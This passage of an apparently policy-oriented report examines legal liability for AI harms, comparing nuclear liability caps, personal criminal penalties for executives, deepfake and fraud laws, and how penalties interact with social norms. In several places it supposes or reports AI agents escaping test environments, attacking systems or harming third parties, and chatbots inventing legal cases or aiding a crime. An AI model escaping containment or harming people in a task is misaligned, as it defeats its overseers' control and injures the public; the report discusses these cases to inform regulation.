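Congress added the second layer in 1975, and it gradually replaced the government's guarantee. Operators pay nothing into it until an accident uses up the first layer. They then pay no more than about $25 million per reactor a year, so raising the full amount could take more than six years. Together, the first two layers make up the liability cap of about $15.5 billion. Kierans and colleagues describe the cap as the maximum insurance available to the industry. If claims went higher, Congress would have to decide what more to do, and could charge the industry again.

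In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers opened a claims office nearby within days and paid living expenses to families who had left their homes. Over the following decades they paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. This was less than the first layer, then $140 million, so other operators contributed nothing. Nobody has ever used the second layer. Most claims over illness failed after more than twenty years of litigation. The Act can stop an operator from arguing that it was not at fault, but only if the regulator declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and the regulator decided that Three Mile Island was not one.

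### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics say that the cap gives operators free protection against the largest accidents, which weakens their reasons to be careful. Estimates of its value differ. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor a year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million.

Defenders of the cap say that no nuclear plants would have been built without it. Before the Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1978, a lower court had found that the two plants in the case would probably not have been completed without it. Much of the evidence for this view came from companies that wanted the protection, but insurers really were reluctant in 1957.

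Shavell's theory suggests that both sides overstate the cap's importance. A cap of $15.5 billion doesn't change the incentives of a company worth $10 billion, which could never have paid more than $10 billion anyway. Japan has no cap, so the owner of the Fukushima plant had unlimited liability, but it had only ¥120 billion of cover for the site. In 2016 the government put the total cost of the disaster at ¥21.5 trillion, and the state had to keep the company in business so that it could continue paying.

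Sharing the cost probably makes operators less careful than the cap does, because the operator at fault in an accident pays the same $158 million per reactor as every other operator. Operators have a stronger reason to be careful, which is the fear of losing their own plants. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, roughly 14 times what the insurers paid in claims and legal costs. Federal regulators and the industry's own inspectors also monitor the plants.

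An AI developer doesn't face the same loss. If its model escapes and damages a power grid, the developer still has the model and its data centres. Weil rejects a Price–Anderson cap for AI on related grounds. He says a cap makes sense if liability is meant to compensate victims, but not if it is meant to reduce the risk. He also says regulators know how to make a reactor safe but not a frontier model. Trout would accept limited liability for a narrow set of catastrophes, with strict liability for the developer alone.

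Channelling would help victims of AI, who may otherwise have to sort out the roles of a developer, a deployer and a cloud provider. But *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident", whereas a release of radiation is easy to recognise. Five developers could also form an industry pool and match the second layer by paying $3 billion each, but a disaster that ruined one of them might frighten investors away from the other four just as the payments came due.

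Lawmakers would need to take particular care over the size of any cap. In 1957 Congress set the nuclear cap at $560 million, more than nine times what private insurers offered. An AI cap set at the most that insurers now offer would be $50 million, an amount the largest developers would hardly notice.

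## Penalties on individuals: executives, engineers and users

Fines, damages and insurance premiums come out of a company's funds. The manager who took the risk may lose very little, and may have left by the time the company pays.

### Why a fine may miss the person who decided

Suppose the head of product at Northlight, the invented developer, is deciding whether to skip the three months of safety tests. She gets a $2 million bonus for an early release. She owns 0.1% of the company, so a $300 million fine would cut the value of her shares by about $300,000. If the chance of that fine is one in ten, her expected loss is $30,000. She therefore skips the tests, even if Northlight would do better to run them.

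Lawmakers can instead attach a consequence to her:

| Consequence | Her loss | Expected loss at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in her shares after Northlight's fine | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| Personal fine | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Repayment of the bonus | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Ten-year ban from frontier developers | $20 million | $2 million |

Only the ban would cost her as much as she gains from the bonus. This assumes she would earn $3 million a year at a frontier developer and $1 million elsewhere. Prison is harder to value in dollars, but nobody can serve her sentence for her. A company, however, may reimburse an executive's fine unless the law forbids it, as the American law against bribing foreign officials does.

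Although a duty to certify documents is not itself a penalty, an executive who has to sign a statement that the tests took place has a reason to find out whether they did, and can't easily claim later that nobody told her.

### What the person has to have known

Criminal laws usually require a guilty state of mind, and which one a law requires determines who can be convicted under it. Suppose an AI agent escapes from one of Northlight's tests because the test environment had an open internet connection.

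| Standard | What a prosecutor would have to prove about the manager |
|---|---|
| Intent or knowledge | She wanted the agent to get out, or knew that it would |
| Recklessness | She knew of a serious risk that it would get out, and went ahead without good reason |
| Negligence | She didn't notice the risk, but a reasonable manager would have |
| Strict responsibility | She had the authority to prevent the escape and did not, whatever she knew |

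Hardly anyone at an AI company intends for an AI to escape, so a law that requires intent would apply to almost nobody. A law that requires only recklessness would cover managers who ignored warnings, but it would also give them a reason to avoid hearing any. American courts can treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, but only if the person believed the fact was probably true and took steps to avoid confirming it. Strict liability removes the advantage of not knowing, but it also punishes some people who did nothing that most of us would call wrong.

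### Twenty years for building superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would impose the heaviest personal penalties of any current AI proposal. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee after the November elections. They will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

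The bill would restrict three kinds of system:

- It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.
- It would ban any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", from a list of six. One is the ability to hack into computers. Another is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.
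- It would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations until a new federal department has rules in place, after which developers would need prior approval. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws on frontier developers.

According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the ban on precursor traits covers developing, possessing, funding and deploying a system, including deployment inside the company. It could therefore apply to an unreleased model like the one that attacked Hugging Face, while much existing AI law may not.

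Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who break the law recklessly could go to prison for up to 20 years. These groups would apparently include a hobbyist working alone but not an employed engineer who follows instructions. That is a sensible way to direct blame upwards, though the sponsors threaten "persons" in general in their own publicity. The company could also lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit the assets and intellectual property involved.

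In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare the 20-year maximum to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is loose, because the American ban on making atomic weapons carries 25 years to life and applies only to people who take part knowingly. S. 321, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, also requires more than recklessness. It would ban trade in AI technology with China and apply the penalties of export-control law, which run up to 20 years in prison, only to people who break the ban "willfully".

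Recklessness matters more because it is unclear what the bill forbids. The definition of a precursor trait covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, which might describe most progress in AI. Reason points out that, in their press release, the sponsors say today's models can hack and automate research, so by their account the bill would outlaw systems already in use. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's role in research. A jury could struggle to decide whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

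American courts can strike down a criminal law that ordinary people can't understand, and they have been stricter about this where prison is at stake. Requiring recklessness helps a little, because the defendant must have been aware of a risk. But it doesn't help much if the risk is defined only as a model having some quality that could lead to something else. A developer may also discover a forbidden trait only by testing the finished model, when the developer already possesses an illegal system. Unless the bill protects developers that promptly report the trait and lock the model down, it would discourage testing.

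The sponsors seem to have noticed part of the problem. Their early summary defined superintelligence as AI able to "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, which some current models arguably do. The definition in the September announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires AI to exceed people across most domains. Casar has since said he wants a "skinny bill" in the new Congress that deals only with AI systems that improve themselves. A narrower bill could properly define self-improvement, which, according to Reason, the present text never does.

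### Signing for the safety report

RAISE Act 2.0, the New York proposal with daily fines for developers, would take a milder approach. PYMNTS reports that a senior officer would have to certify a developer's filings, including quarterly reports on research carried out by AI. Knowingly filing a false document with a New York public office is already a crime, so an officer who knowingly certified a false filing could be prosecuted even without a special AI offence.

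New York's Department of Financial Services, which houses the state's new AI office, has tried something similar in cybersecurity. Every year, the chief executive and the head of information security at each bank or insurer it supervises must sign a statement. They can confirm that the company materially complied with the department's rules, or admit that it did not and give a timetable for fixing the problems. The second option is useful because an executive who could only confirm compliance or refuse to sign would be under pressure to confirm it.

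The best-known model is the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executives and chief financial officers of public companies to certify that they have read each annual and quarterly report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to 10 years in prison, and willfully doing so up to 20.

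Many companies responded by having lower-level managers certify their own parts to the executives above them. An AI developer could benefit from a similar chain of certifications. At OpenAI, one team saw warning signs that the company's leaders did not understand. A manager who had to sign for that team's incident list would have had to ask about those signs.

Prosecutors have found the criminal penalty hard to use because certifying false accounts doesn't prove that an executive knew they were false. The first chief executive they charged under it was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and some testified that he had directed the fraud. He said they had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on all counts.

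Certification may still have changed behavior, though perhaps not entirely for the better. The accounting researchers Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that companies manipulated their accounts less after the Act but did more to improve their reported results through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending. The Act changed many things at once, so nobody can attribute this shift to the signatures alone. Accountants have detailed standards for what a true report contains, but AI safety has few, so a certificate that a model is "safe" would be little more than an opinion. An officer can, however, honestly certify that a test took place on a certain date.

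### The executive and the rats

American food and drug law doesn't require prosecutors to prove that an executive knew about a violation. In 1970 and 1971, federal inspectors found rats in two warehouses of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. They wrote to its president, John Park, about the second warehouse. When they returned in 1972, conditions had improved but the rats were still there. The company pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and argued that he had delegated the matter to people he trusted, but he lost and the court fined him $250.

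The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1975. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a prosecutor has to show that the executive had the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation, or to correct it promptly, and failed to do so. An executive can argue that prevention was impossible, but not knowing about the violation is no defence. A first offence is a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison.

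Courts have since gone beyond small fines and sent executives to prison. Four executives of the medical company Synthes received five to nine months in 2011 after the company tested a bone cement on patients without approval and three of them died during surgery. In 2015 the owners of an Iowa egg producer, Jack and Peter DeCoster, received three months each over a salmonella outbreak that sickened thousands of people. They had not known the eggs were infected and argued that prison without guilty knowledge was unconstitutional, but an appeal court upheld the sentences by two votes to one.

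These sentences are short, but executives dread them, and research on deterrence suggests that the first few months of a sentence deter more than the last few years. However, prosecutors rarely use the doctrine, so punishment is uncertain, and nobody has measured whether it has made food and medicines safer.

It would also need adapting for AI. Park had a clear duty to keep rats away from food. A duty to isolate tests from the internet is nearly as clear, so punishing a responsible executive who neglects it after one written warning seems fair. A duty to prevent "catastrophic risk" is not clear at all, and holding executives strictly responsible for it would mostly punish them for bad luck.

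### Boeing and its pilot

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, software called MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had expanded the software during development so that it could also act at low speeds. The FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not know this, and they let Boeing leave MCAS out of the manuals.

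In January 2021 Boeing made a deal with federal prosecutors to avoid trial on a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, of which only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Most of the rest went to airlines. The Justice Department said senior managers had not facilitated the misconduct.

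Prosecutors then charged one of the pilots, Mark Forkner. They had a message in which he told a colleague he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyers said Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change to MCAS and that the company and the government had made him a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Texas acquitted him in less than two hours.

Boeing had admitted to a deception by its employees, but a jury acquitted the main employee accused of it. The two outcomes are legally compatible because Boeing's admission was never tested at trial, and a company is responsible for what its staff do at work, while Forkner's guilt depended on what he personally knew and intended. Knowledge at a large company is often divided. At Boeing, the engineers knew what MCAS did, and Forkner knew what the FAA had been told. An AI developer could have the same problem if one team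 knew what a model could do and another described it to the regulator.

The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, faced no criminal charge. In September 2022 he paid $1 million to settle the Securities and Exchange Commission's claim that he had misled investors about the plane's safety, without admitting wrongdoing. He had left Boeing with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the 2021 deal, but a year later agreed to drop the charge in return for further payments and spending on safety. A judge dismissed the case in November 2025, and nobody has gone to prison over the crashes.

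A rule like Park's might have made an executive with authority over what Boeing told the FAA liable without proof of a lie, but the court would still have had to determine which executive that was. Britain addresses this problem in banking by making each senior manager accept written responsibility for named parts of the business. When a botched computer migration in 2018 locked TSB customers out of their accounts, the bank's former chief information officer had to pay £81,620 in 2023 for failing to take reasonable steps to manage a supplier. An AI law could likewise require each developer to name in advance who is responsible for isolating tests and who is responsible for reporting incidents.

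### Scapegoats, silence and emigration

Forkner was acquitted, but Rafaela Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was the safety driver in an Uber test car that hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. She had been watching a television programme on her phone. Federal investigators also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking, but prosecutors declined to charge the company. The person closest to an accident is the easiest to prosecute, and at an AI developer that would often be the junior engineer on duty. Limiting liability to people with the authority to stop a test would protect junior staff better than relying on prosecutors to charge senior people.

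Personal liability could also make people inside a company say less. A company has no constitutional right to refuse to hand over evidence against itself, but its employees may refuse to testify if their answers could incriminate them. After an escape, lawyers would tell the people who know most to keep quiet. Those people might also stop writing down their doubts before anything went wrong. Criminal penalties for lying to a regulator or destroying records cause less of this problem, because staff can avoid them by telling the truth. Penalties for the accident itself cause more of it, which is a good reason to confine them to people who ignored a clear warning.

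Some researchers might move to places such as London or Singapore, since they are in demand everywhere and could face 20 years in an American prison. Landes adds that a pause without an international agreement could give competitors an advantage without reducing the danger. The bill directs the United States to seek such agreements but would apply even without them. But executives still run drug companies in the United States fifty years after Park, although they know that prosecutions are rare. Some of the people who might leave also want the ban. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), supporters include current staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Researchers are probably more likely to leave if the offence is vague, since they can accept a serious penalty for something easy to avoid.

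### Users who make intimate deepfakes

Users usually intend what they do, so their state of mind is usually not difficult to establish. But they are far more numerous than executives and harder to find.

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic fake made with AI. Publishing a fake image of an adult is a crime only if the publisher also intends or causes harm. The maximum sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The offence took effect immediately, and in April 2026 an Ohio man who pleaded guilty became the first person convicted under the Act. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

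The Act punishes people who publish fakes or threaten to, but it doesn't generally cover someone who makes a fake of an adult and keeps it. A House bill from April 2025, listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), would also prohibit making them. A company isn't subject to the Act's criminal offence or its removal duty merely because it offers an app that makes people in photographs appear naked.

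The EU has started by regulating the app. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned anyone from placing on the market, putting into service or using AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent (The Brussels Times, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and victims can complain to them or go to court.

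In practice, the ban mainly binds companies and professional users. The AI Act exempts individuals from a deployer's duties when they use AI for purely personal purposes, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate probably doesn't break the Act. Such cases fall under national criminal law, and another EU law gives member states until June 2027 to criminalize creating and sharing these images where this is likely to cause serious harm.

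The American approach can miss anonymous publishers, and the European one can miss software already on people's computers. Most of these apps, however, need an app store or a search engine to find customers, and an app store can cut off users much faster than prosecutors can charge them. On the first day of the ban, the European Commission used a separate law to ask Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep the apps out.

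### Fraud, hacking and closed accounts

Most other crimes committed with AI don't need a new offence. Fraud is illegal whether a person or a chatbot wrote the email, and American wire fraud already carries up to 20 years in prison. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave a man a suspended three-year sentence for making a computer virus with the help of generative AI, under a law that predates chatbots. Some lawmakers still want specific offences, and the AI Fraud Accountability Act, which Steptoe listed as pending in August, would prohibit impersonating people digitally. Impersonation to steal money is already illegal, so the act's main use may be to state clearly what is wrong.

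An AI provider can close a user's account in seconds, faster than a court can act, even if the user is anonymous or abroad. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned a criminal who used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. But a banned user can open another account, switch to a rival or download an open model. A provider may also ban innocent people by mistake, without a hearing before a judge.

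Banning a user also does nothing about the danger that person poses outside the chat. In June 2025 OpenAI closed the account of a user in British Columbia over violent content. Staff discussed telling the police, but the company decided that the case did not meet its threshold for doing so. In February 2026 that person killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI later found that the shooter had opened a second account. A duty to report specific, credible threats would be easier to defend than a duty to report every violent conversation, which would send the police huge numbers of harmless conversations from novelists and people in distress.

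### Lawyers and invented cases

Chatbots sometimes invent legal cases, and lawyers keep citing them. Courts have penalised some of these lawyers, which serves as an unplanned experiment in penalising individual users. Enforcement here is about as direct as it can be, because the lawyers are identifiable, the judge has power over them, and the opposing side has a strong incentive to check their citations.

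The first well-known sanction came in June 2023, when a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing six invented cases in a suit against the airline Avianca. Newspapers around the world covered it, so most lawyers probably knew of the risk. Penalties then grew. In May 2025 two law firms had to pay about $31,000 in a California insurance case. In July a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to their professional regulators, saying in effect that fines and embarrassment weren't working. By spring 2026 one lawyer in Oregon owed about $110,000 in fines and costs.

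The practice does not appear to have declined. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with invented material. It held about 120 cases in May 2025, about 500 in early November and more than 1,200 by April 2026. It grew by roughly 60 cases a month in the first period and 140 a month in the second.

Sanctions may still have some effect despite these totals. Many more lawyers use AI than in 2023, judges have learned to look for fakes, and the database covers many countries and includes people who represent themselves and have no licence to lose. The share of AI-assisted filings with invented cases may have dropped while the total rose, but nobody has the figures to check.

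A typical fine may be too small to make checking citations worthwhile. Suppose it takes $400 of a lawyer's time to check the citations in a filing. If one AI-written filing in twenty contains an invented case and the court notices half of those, a $5,000 fine has an expected cost of 1/20 × 1/2 × $5,000 = $125, which is less than the cost of checking. A $110,000 penalty has an expected cost of $2,750, which is more. But few lawyers seem to have calculated anything. Most said that they had trusted the software or were in a hurry, and a larger fine has little effect on somebody who doesn't think there is anything to check. A court filing system that automatically looked up every citation would probably prevent more of these mistakes than further fines would.

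### When a chatbot helps with a crime

When a lawyer cites a case that a chatbot invented, courts blame the lawyer rather than the chatbot's developer, because the lawyer had a duty to check it. Blaming only the user is harder to justify when the user intends to hurt someone and the system helps.

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A year later, in April 2026, Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, which he accuses of facilitating the shooting. He said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would face a murder charge. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual information available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal.

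Uthmeier's comparison leaves out the main obstacle, which is intent. A human accomplice is guilty because he meant to help. A chatbot has no intent that the law recognises, and the developer's staff had probably never seen the conversation. In a 2023 civil case, the US Supreme Court refused to hold Twitter responsible for a terrorist attack merely because the company had let the group behind the attack use its service and had not done enough to remove them. The court required conscious participation in the wrong. An AI developer is in a weaker position than Twitter because its product writes the answers, but the intent that ordinary criminal law requires is still missing.

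Uthmeier now wants a new law under which technology companies whose chatbots "participate in criminal activity" would face heavy fines, payments to victims and a monitor, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. It is only a proposal to legislators so far. The law would avoid the problem of intent by holding the company responsible, and the monitor could require changes that a fine would not. By contrast, Dean Ball's plan would shield certified developers from claims over misuse.

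A developer's liability depends almost entirely on what "participate" means. If a user asks when a university cafeteria is busiest, the chatbot has contributed to a shooting only in the sense that a map has, and a company can't prevent that without refusing many ordinary questions. If the user has already described a plan to kill people and the chatbot then recommends ammunition, the developer could have trained it to refuse. The case against a company is stronger still if its own systems flagged the conversation and nobody acted. Florida could amend the law to penalise a developer only where the conversation itself showed the danger. In other cases, only the user would be liable.

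## How law and public norms change each other

Most people who could commit fraud with a chatbot don't, because they think fraud is wrong or would be ashamed if their friends found out. Few of them have worked out their chance of arrest. A social norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people uphold without the state's involvement, by approving or disapproving of what others do. A law is much easier to enforce when a norm supports it, and passing a law can strengthen or weaken the norm.

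### What a law does besides threaten

A law can influence people by stating what is wrong, apart from the penalty it threatens. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described this expressive effect in *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996). One of his examples is the duty to clean up after a dog, which the authorities rarely enforce. Many owners obey anyway, because they expect passers-by to disapprove if they don't.

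In *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), Richard McAdams explained how law might influence behaviour. Some laws help people coordinate. Drivers follow a give-way sign because they expect other drivers to follow it too, and they want to avoid a crash. Other laws inform people about public attitudes. When a city bans smoking in restaurants, smokers learn that more of their neighbours object to smoke than they had thought, so they expect more complaints.

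A law that only helped AI developers coordinate would do little while they are in a race that rewards cutting corners. Laws are more promising as a source of information. When a law requires safety tests, engineers and customers learn that skipping them is misconduct and not just a business decision.

Expressive effects are difficult to measure because most laws also carry a real penalty. The economist Patricia Funk (2007) found an exception in Switzerland, where some cantons fined people a token sum for not voting. Turnout fell when cantons abolished the fines, although they had been too small to deter anyone. The effect may be weaker for AI safety rules, because a safety test may take a company months while voting takes an hour.

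People also obey laws they dislike if they accept the authority behind them. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago and re-interviewed about half of them a year later. Those who saw the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking fewer everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering, and legitimacy mattered more than fear of getting caught. Their view of legitimacy depended largely on how fairly the authorities treated people. But Tyler relied on self-reports, and in 2017 Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded that research had not yet shown that making authorities seem fairer causes people to obey.

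If Tyler is right, OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out matters outside court too, because engineers at other companies who agree with it may see the next rule as politically motivated.

### When a fine becomes a price

A penalty can also weaken people's existing motive to follow a rule. Economists call this crowding out, and the standard example comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded how many parents collected their children late over 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving ten minutes or more late, and they dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

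| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled, and it stayed high after the fine was removed. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but once there was a fine, they saw the extra time as a service they could buy. The service was cheap compared with a babysitter, who earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

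Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation based on what parents expected the centre to do, not on guilt. The contract didn't mention lateness, so parents may have worried that the centre would eventually do something drastic, such as expel the child. Once the centre introduced the fine, parents could infer that paying 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and removing the fine didn't bring the worry back.

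The result may not generalize. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar situation to people in an online survey, who expected to be late less often if there was a fine. Such predictions are weaker evidence than parents' actual behavior, but lateness also fell among real parents in a French city, where the fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. The city also explained how lateness burdened the staff and kept exclusion as a last resort. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves thought a very large fine would probably have stopped lateness.

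Unlike a parent, a large company has lawyers who routinely calculate what penalties will cost, so it may have less guilt to crowd out. The second explanation applies to companies more easily, because a developer worth billions can infer from California's cap of $1 million per violation roughly how seriously the state takes a missing incident report. Crowding out could still affect the people inside the company. An engineer who objects to skipping a test has a weaker argument if her manager can answer that the company has budgeted for the fine.

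### What publicity adds to a penalty

In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade journals whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff. The cutoff was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared what happened after penalties just above the cutoff with what happened after penalties just below it. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so companies could not try to stay under it, and the workplaces on either side were otherwise much alike.

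Johnson measured the effect on other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. When inspectors later visited them, they found 73% fewer violations if there had been a press release. Serious accidents also became rarer. By comparison, earlier research cited in Johnson's 2017 draft found that inspecting a workplace reduces its own later violations by 28% to 48%. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The draft had put the figure at "at least 40", so the number depends heavily on the method, but either estimate is large given how little a press release costs.

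Employers seem to have feared their own workers' reactions most. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) notes that compliance improved a lot where unions were strong and not at all where they were weak. Customers can react too. A flavouring manufacturer lost Starbucks as a customer a week after its press release, according to the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy.

Each press release in the study reported violations that an inspector had already found, so the study doesn't show that publicity can replace inspections. Frontier AI also differs from the industries Johnson studied. Many of those workplaces had probably never thought about OSHA until a neighbour appeared in the newspaper, whereas the few frontier developers follow one another's troubles closely. However, AI researchers are hard to replace, so even without a union they have some of the bargaining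 power that made publicity work.

Stock market data provide better evidence for large companies. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their finances. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and reputational losses, through lower sales and more expensive financing, were more than 7.5 times as large. In Britain, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, found reputational losses of nearly nine times the fine.

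But the British companies lost reputation only when they had harmed their own customers or investors. An earlier version of the study by Armour and colleagues found that share prices, if anything, rose slightly on news of a fine for harming third parties. The three economists concluded in a VoxEU column that fines for harming third parties should be much larger, since the market adds no penalty of its own.

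This is bad news for AI safety, because an escaped agent mostly harms third parties. Patients whose records sit behind an Australian government portal didn't choose OpenAI and can't leave it. Suppose Northlight gains $40 million by skipping its tests and has a one in ten chance of a $300 million fine. If the failure harmed its customers and the British ratio held, the fine would come with another $2.7 billion in lost reputation, bringing the expected loss to $300 million. If the failure harmed only strangers, the expected loss would be $30 million, and Northlight would skip the tests. The ratio comes from much smaller fines and is unlikely to hold for one this large, but harming customers probably does damage a company's reputation more than harming strangers.

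Publicity can also backfire. Manwaring and Regan (2024) studied property tax in Uganda and found that people complied less after learning how others behaved, because they had overestimated how many others paid. Simple reminders about enforcement worked better. A regulator that announces that every leading laboratory has lost control of its agents might likewise persuade each laboratory that losing control is normal.

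### Pulp mills and their neighbours

Some companies do more than the law requires because people nearby insist on it. *Social Licence and Environmental Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002) studied 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, mainly through about 70 interviews. Pulp mills can pollute rivers and smell bad, and their unreliable profits give them good reason to spend no more than they must. Yet on average these mills released only 37% of the water pollution their permits allowed.

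Mill managers talked about a "social licence", meaning acceptance by the community. One said, "We have to continuously convince the public we have a right to exist." At another mill, managers feared bad publicity more than legal penalties. Local people could complain to regulators, sue, or press for a stricter permit next time. Some customers also made demands, especially in Europe, where buyers in the 1990s wanted paper bleached without chlorine.

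A mill may stay well below its limit just to avoid exceeding it by accident, so the 37% doesn't measure the effect of social pressure. Gunningham and colleagues also didn't choose the mills at random and could not quantify the pressure each one faced. A companion article by Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, *Sources of Corporate Environmental Performance*, attributes large improvements over 30 years to stricter regulation and growing political pressure. The neighbours were therefore asking mills to go beyond a legal minimum that was already rising. The same researchers also studied trucking, an industry of many small firms that the public rarely notices, and found that social norms and pressures were not enough there (*When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*, 2009).

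People living near an AI developer can't notice its dangerous work the way they can smell pollution from a factory. Data centres are the exception, because the AI industry needs land, water and electricity for them from people who can refuse.

### Laws that juries won't apply

Whether a law is enforced also depends on norms. Victims have to report violations and jurors have to convict, and Becker noted that jurors may refuse if the punishment is very severe. The legal scholar Dan Kahan argued in 2000 that such refusals suggest to everyone else that the conduct wasn't so bad, so a law much harsher than the public supports can backfire. He recommended starting with a penalty that people are willing to impose and raising it as disapproval grows.

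This conflicts with the lesson of the day-care centres, where a mild penalty softened attitudes. Both could be right, because a first penalty has to be small enough for a jury to impose but large enough that nobody mistakes it for a fee. Kahan's view implies that the 20-year sentences in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would be hard to impose, at least while jurors use the defendant's product every day and see nothing wrong with it.

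### Drink-driving

Before 1967, prosecutors in English drunk-driving cases had to prove that the driver was unfit to drive, and jurors who drove home from the pub themselves were often reluctant to convict. The Road Safety Act 1967 replaced the judgement of fitness with a limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, and let the police demand a breath test.

The sociologist H. Laurence Ross found that deaths and serious injuries during weekend drinking hours immediately fell by about two-thirds. Attitudes don't change overnight, so the likely reason is that drivers expected the police to catch them. The effect faded over the next few years as drivers discovered how rarely the police tested anyone.

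Attitudes to drink-driving did eventually change. According to the British government, more than half of male drivers in 1979 admitted to drink-driving every week, and by 2014, 92% of people said they would be ashamed to be caught. Deaths from drink-driving fell from 1,640 in 1979 to 230 in 2012, although the legal alcohol limit stayed the same. But cars also became safer and policing stricter, so shame doesn't explain the whole fall.

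A few studies separate the two influences better. Benjamin Hansen (2015) compared drivers in Washington State whose blood alcohol was just above the legal limit with drivers just below it. People around both groups had the same attitudes, but only the drivers above the limit faced the penalties, and they were about 17% less likely to be caught driving drunk again. This is good evidence that penalties work on people who have experienced them. The study can't measure how many other people never drove drunk because they thought it was wrong.

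Comparisons between American states are harder to interpret. Thomas Dee (2001) estimated that lowering the limit to 0.08% cut traffic deaths by about 7%, but Donald Freeman (2007) found no effect using data from more years and more states. States tend to pass such laws when opinion has already turned against drunk drivers, so a study can easily credit the law with a decline that had already begun. Freeman did find fewer deaths where officials could suspend a licence without waiting for a court.

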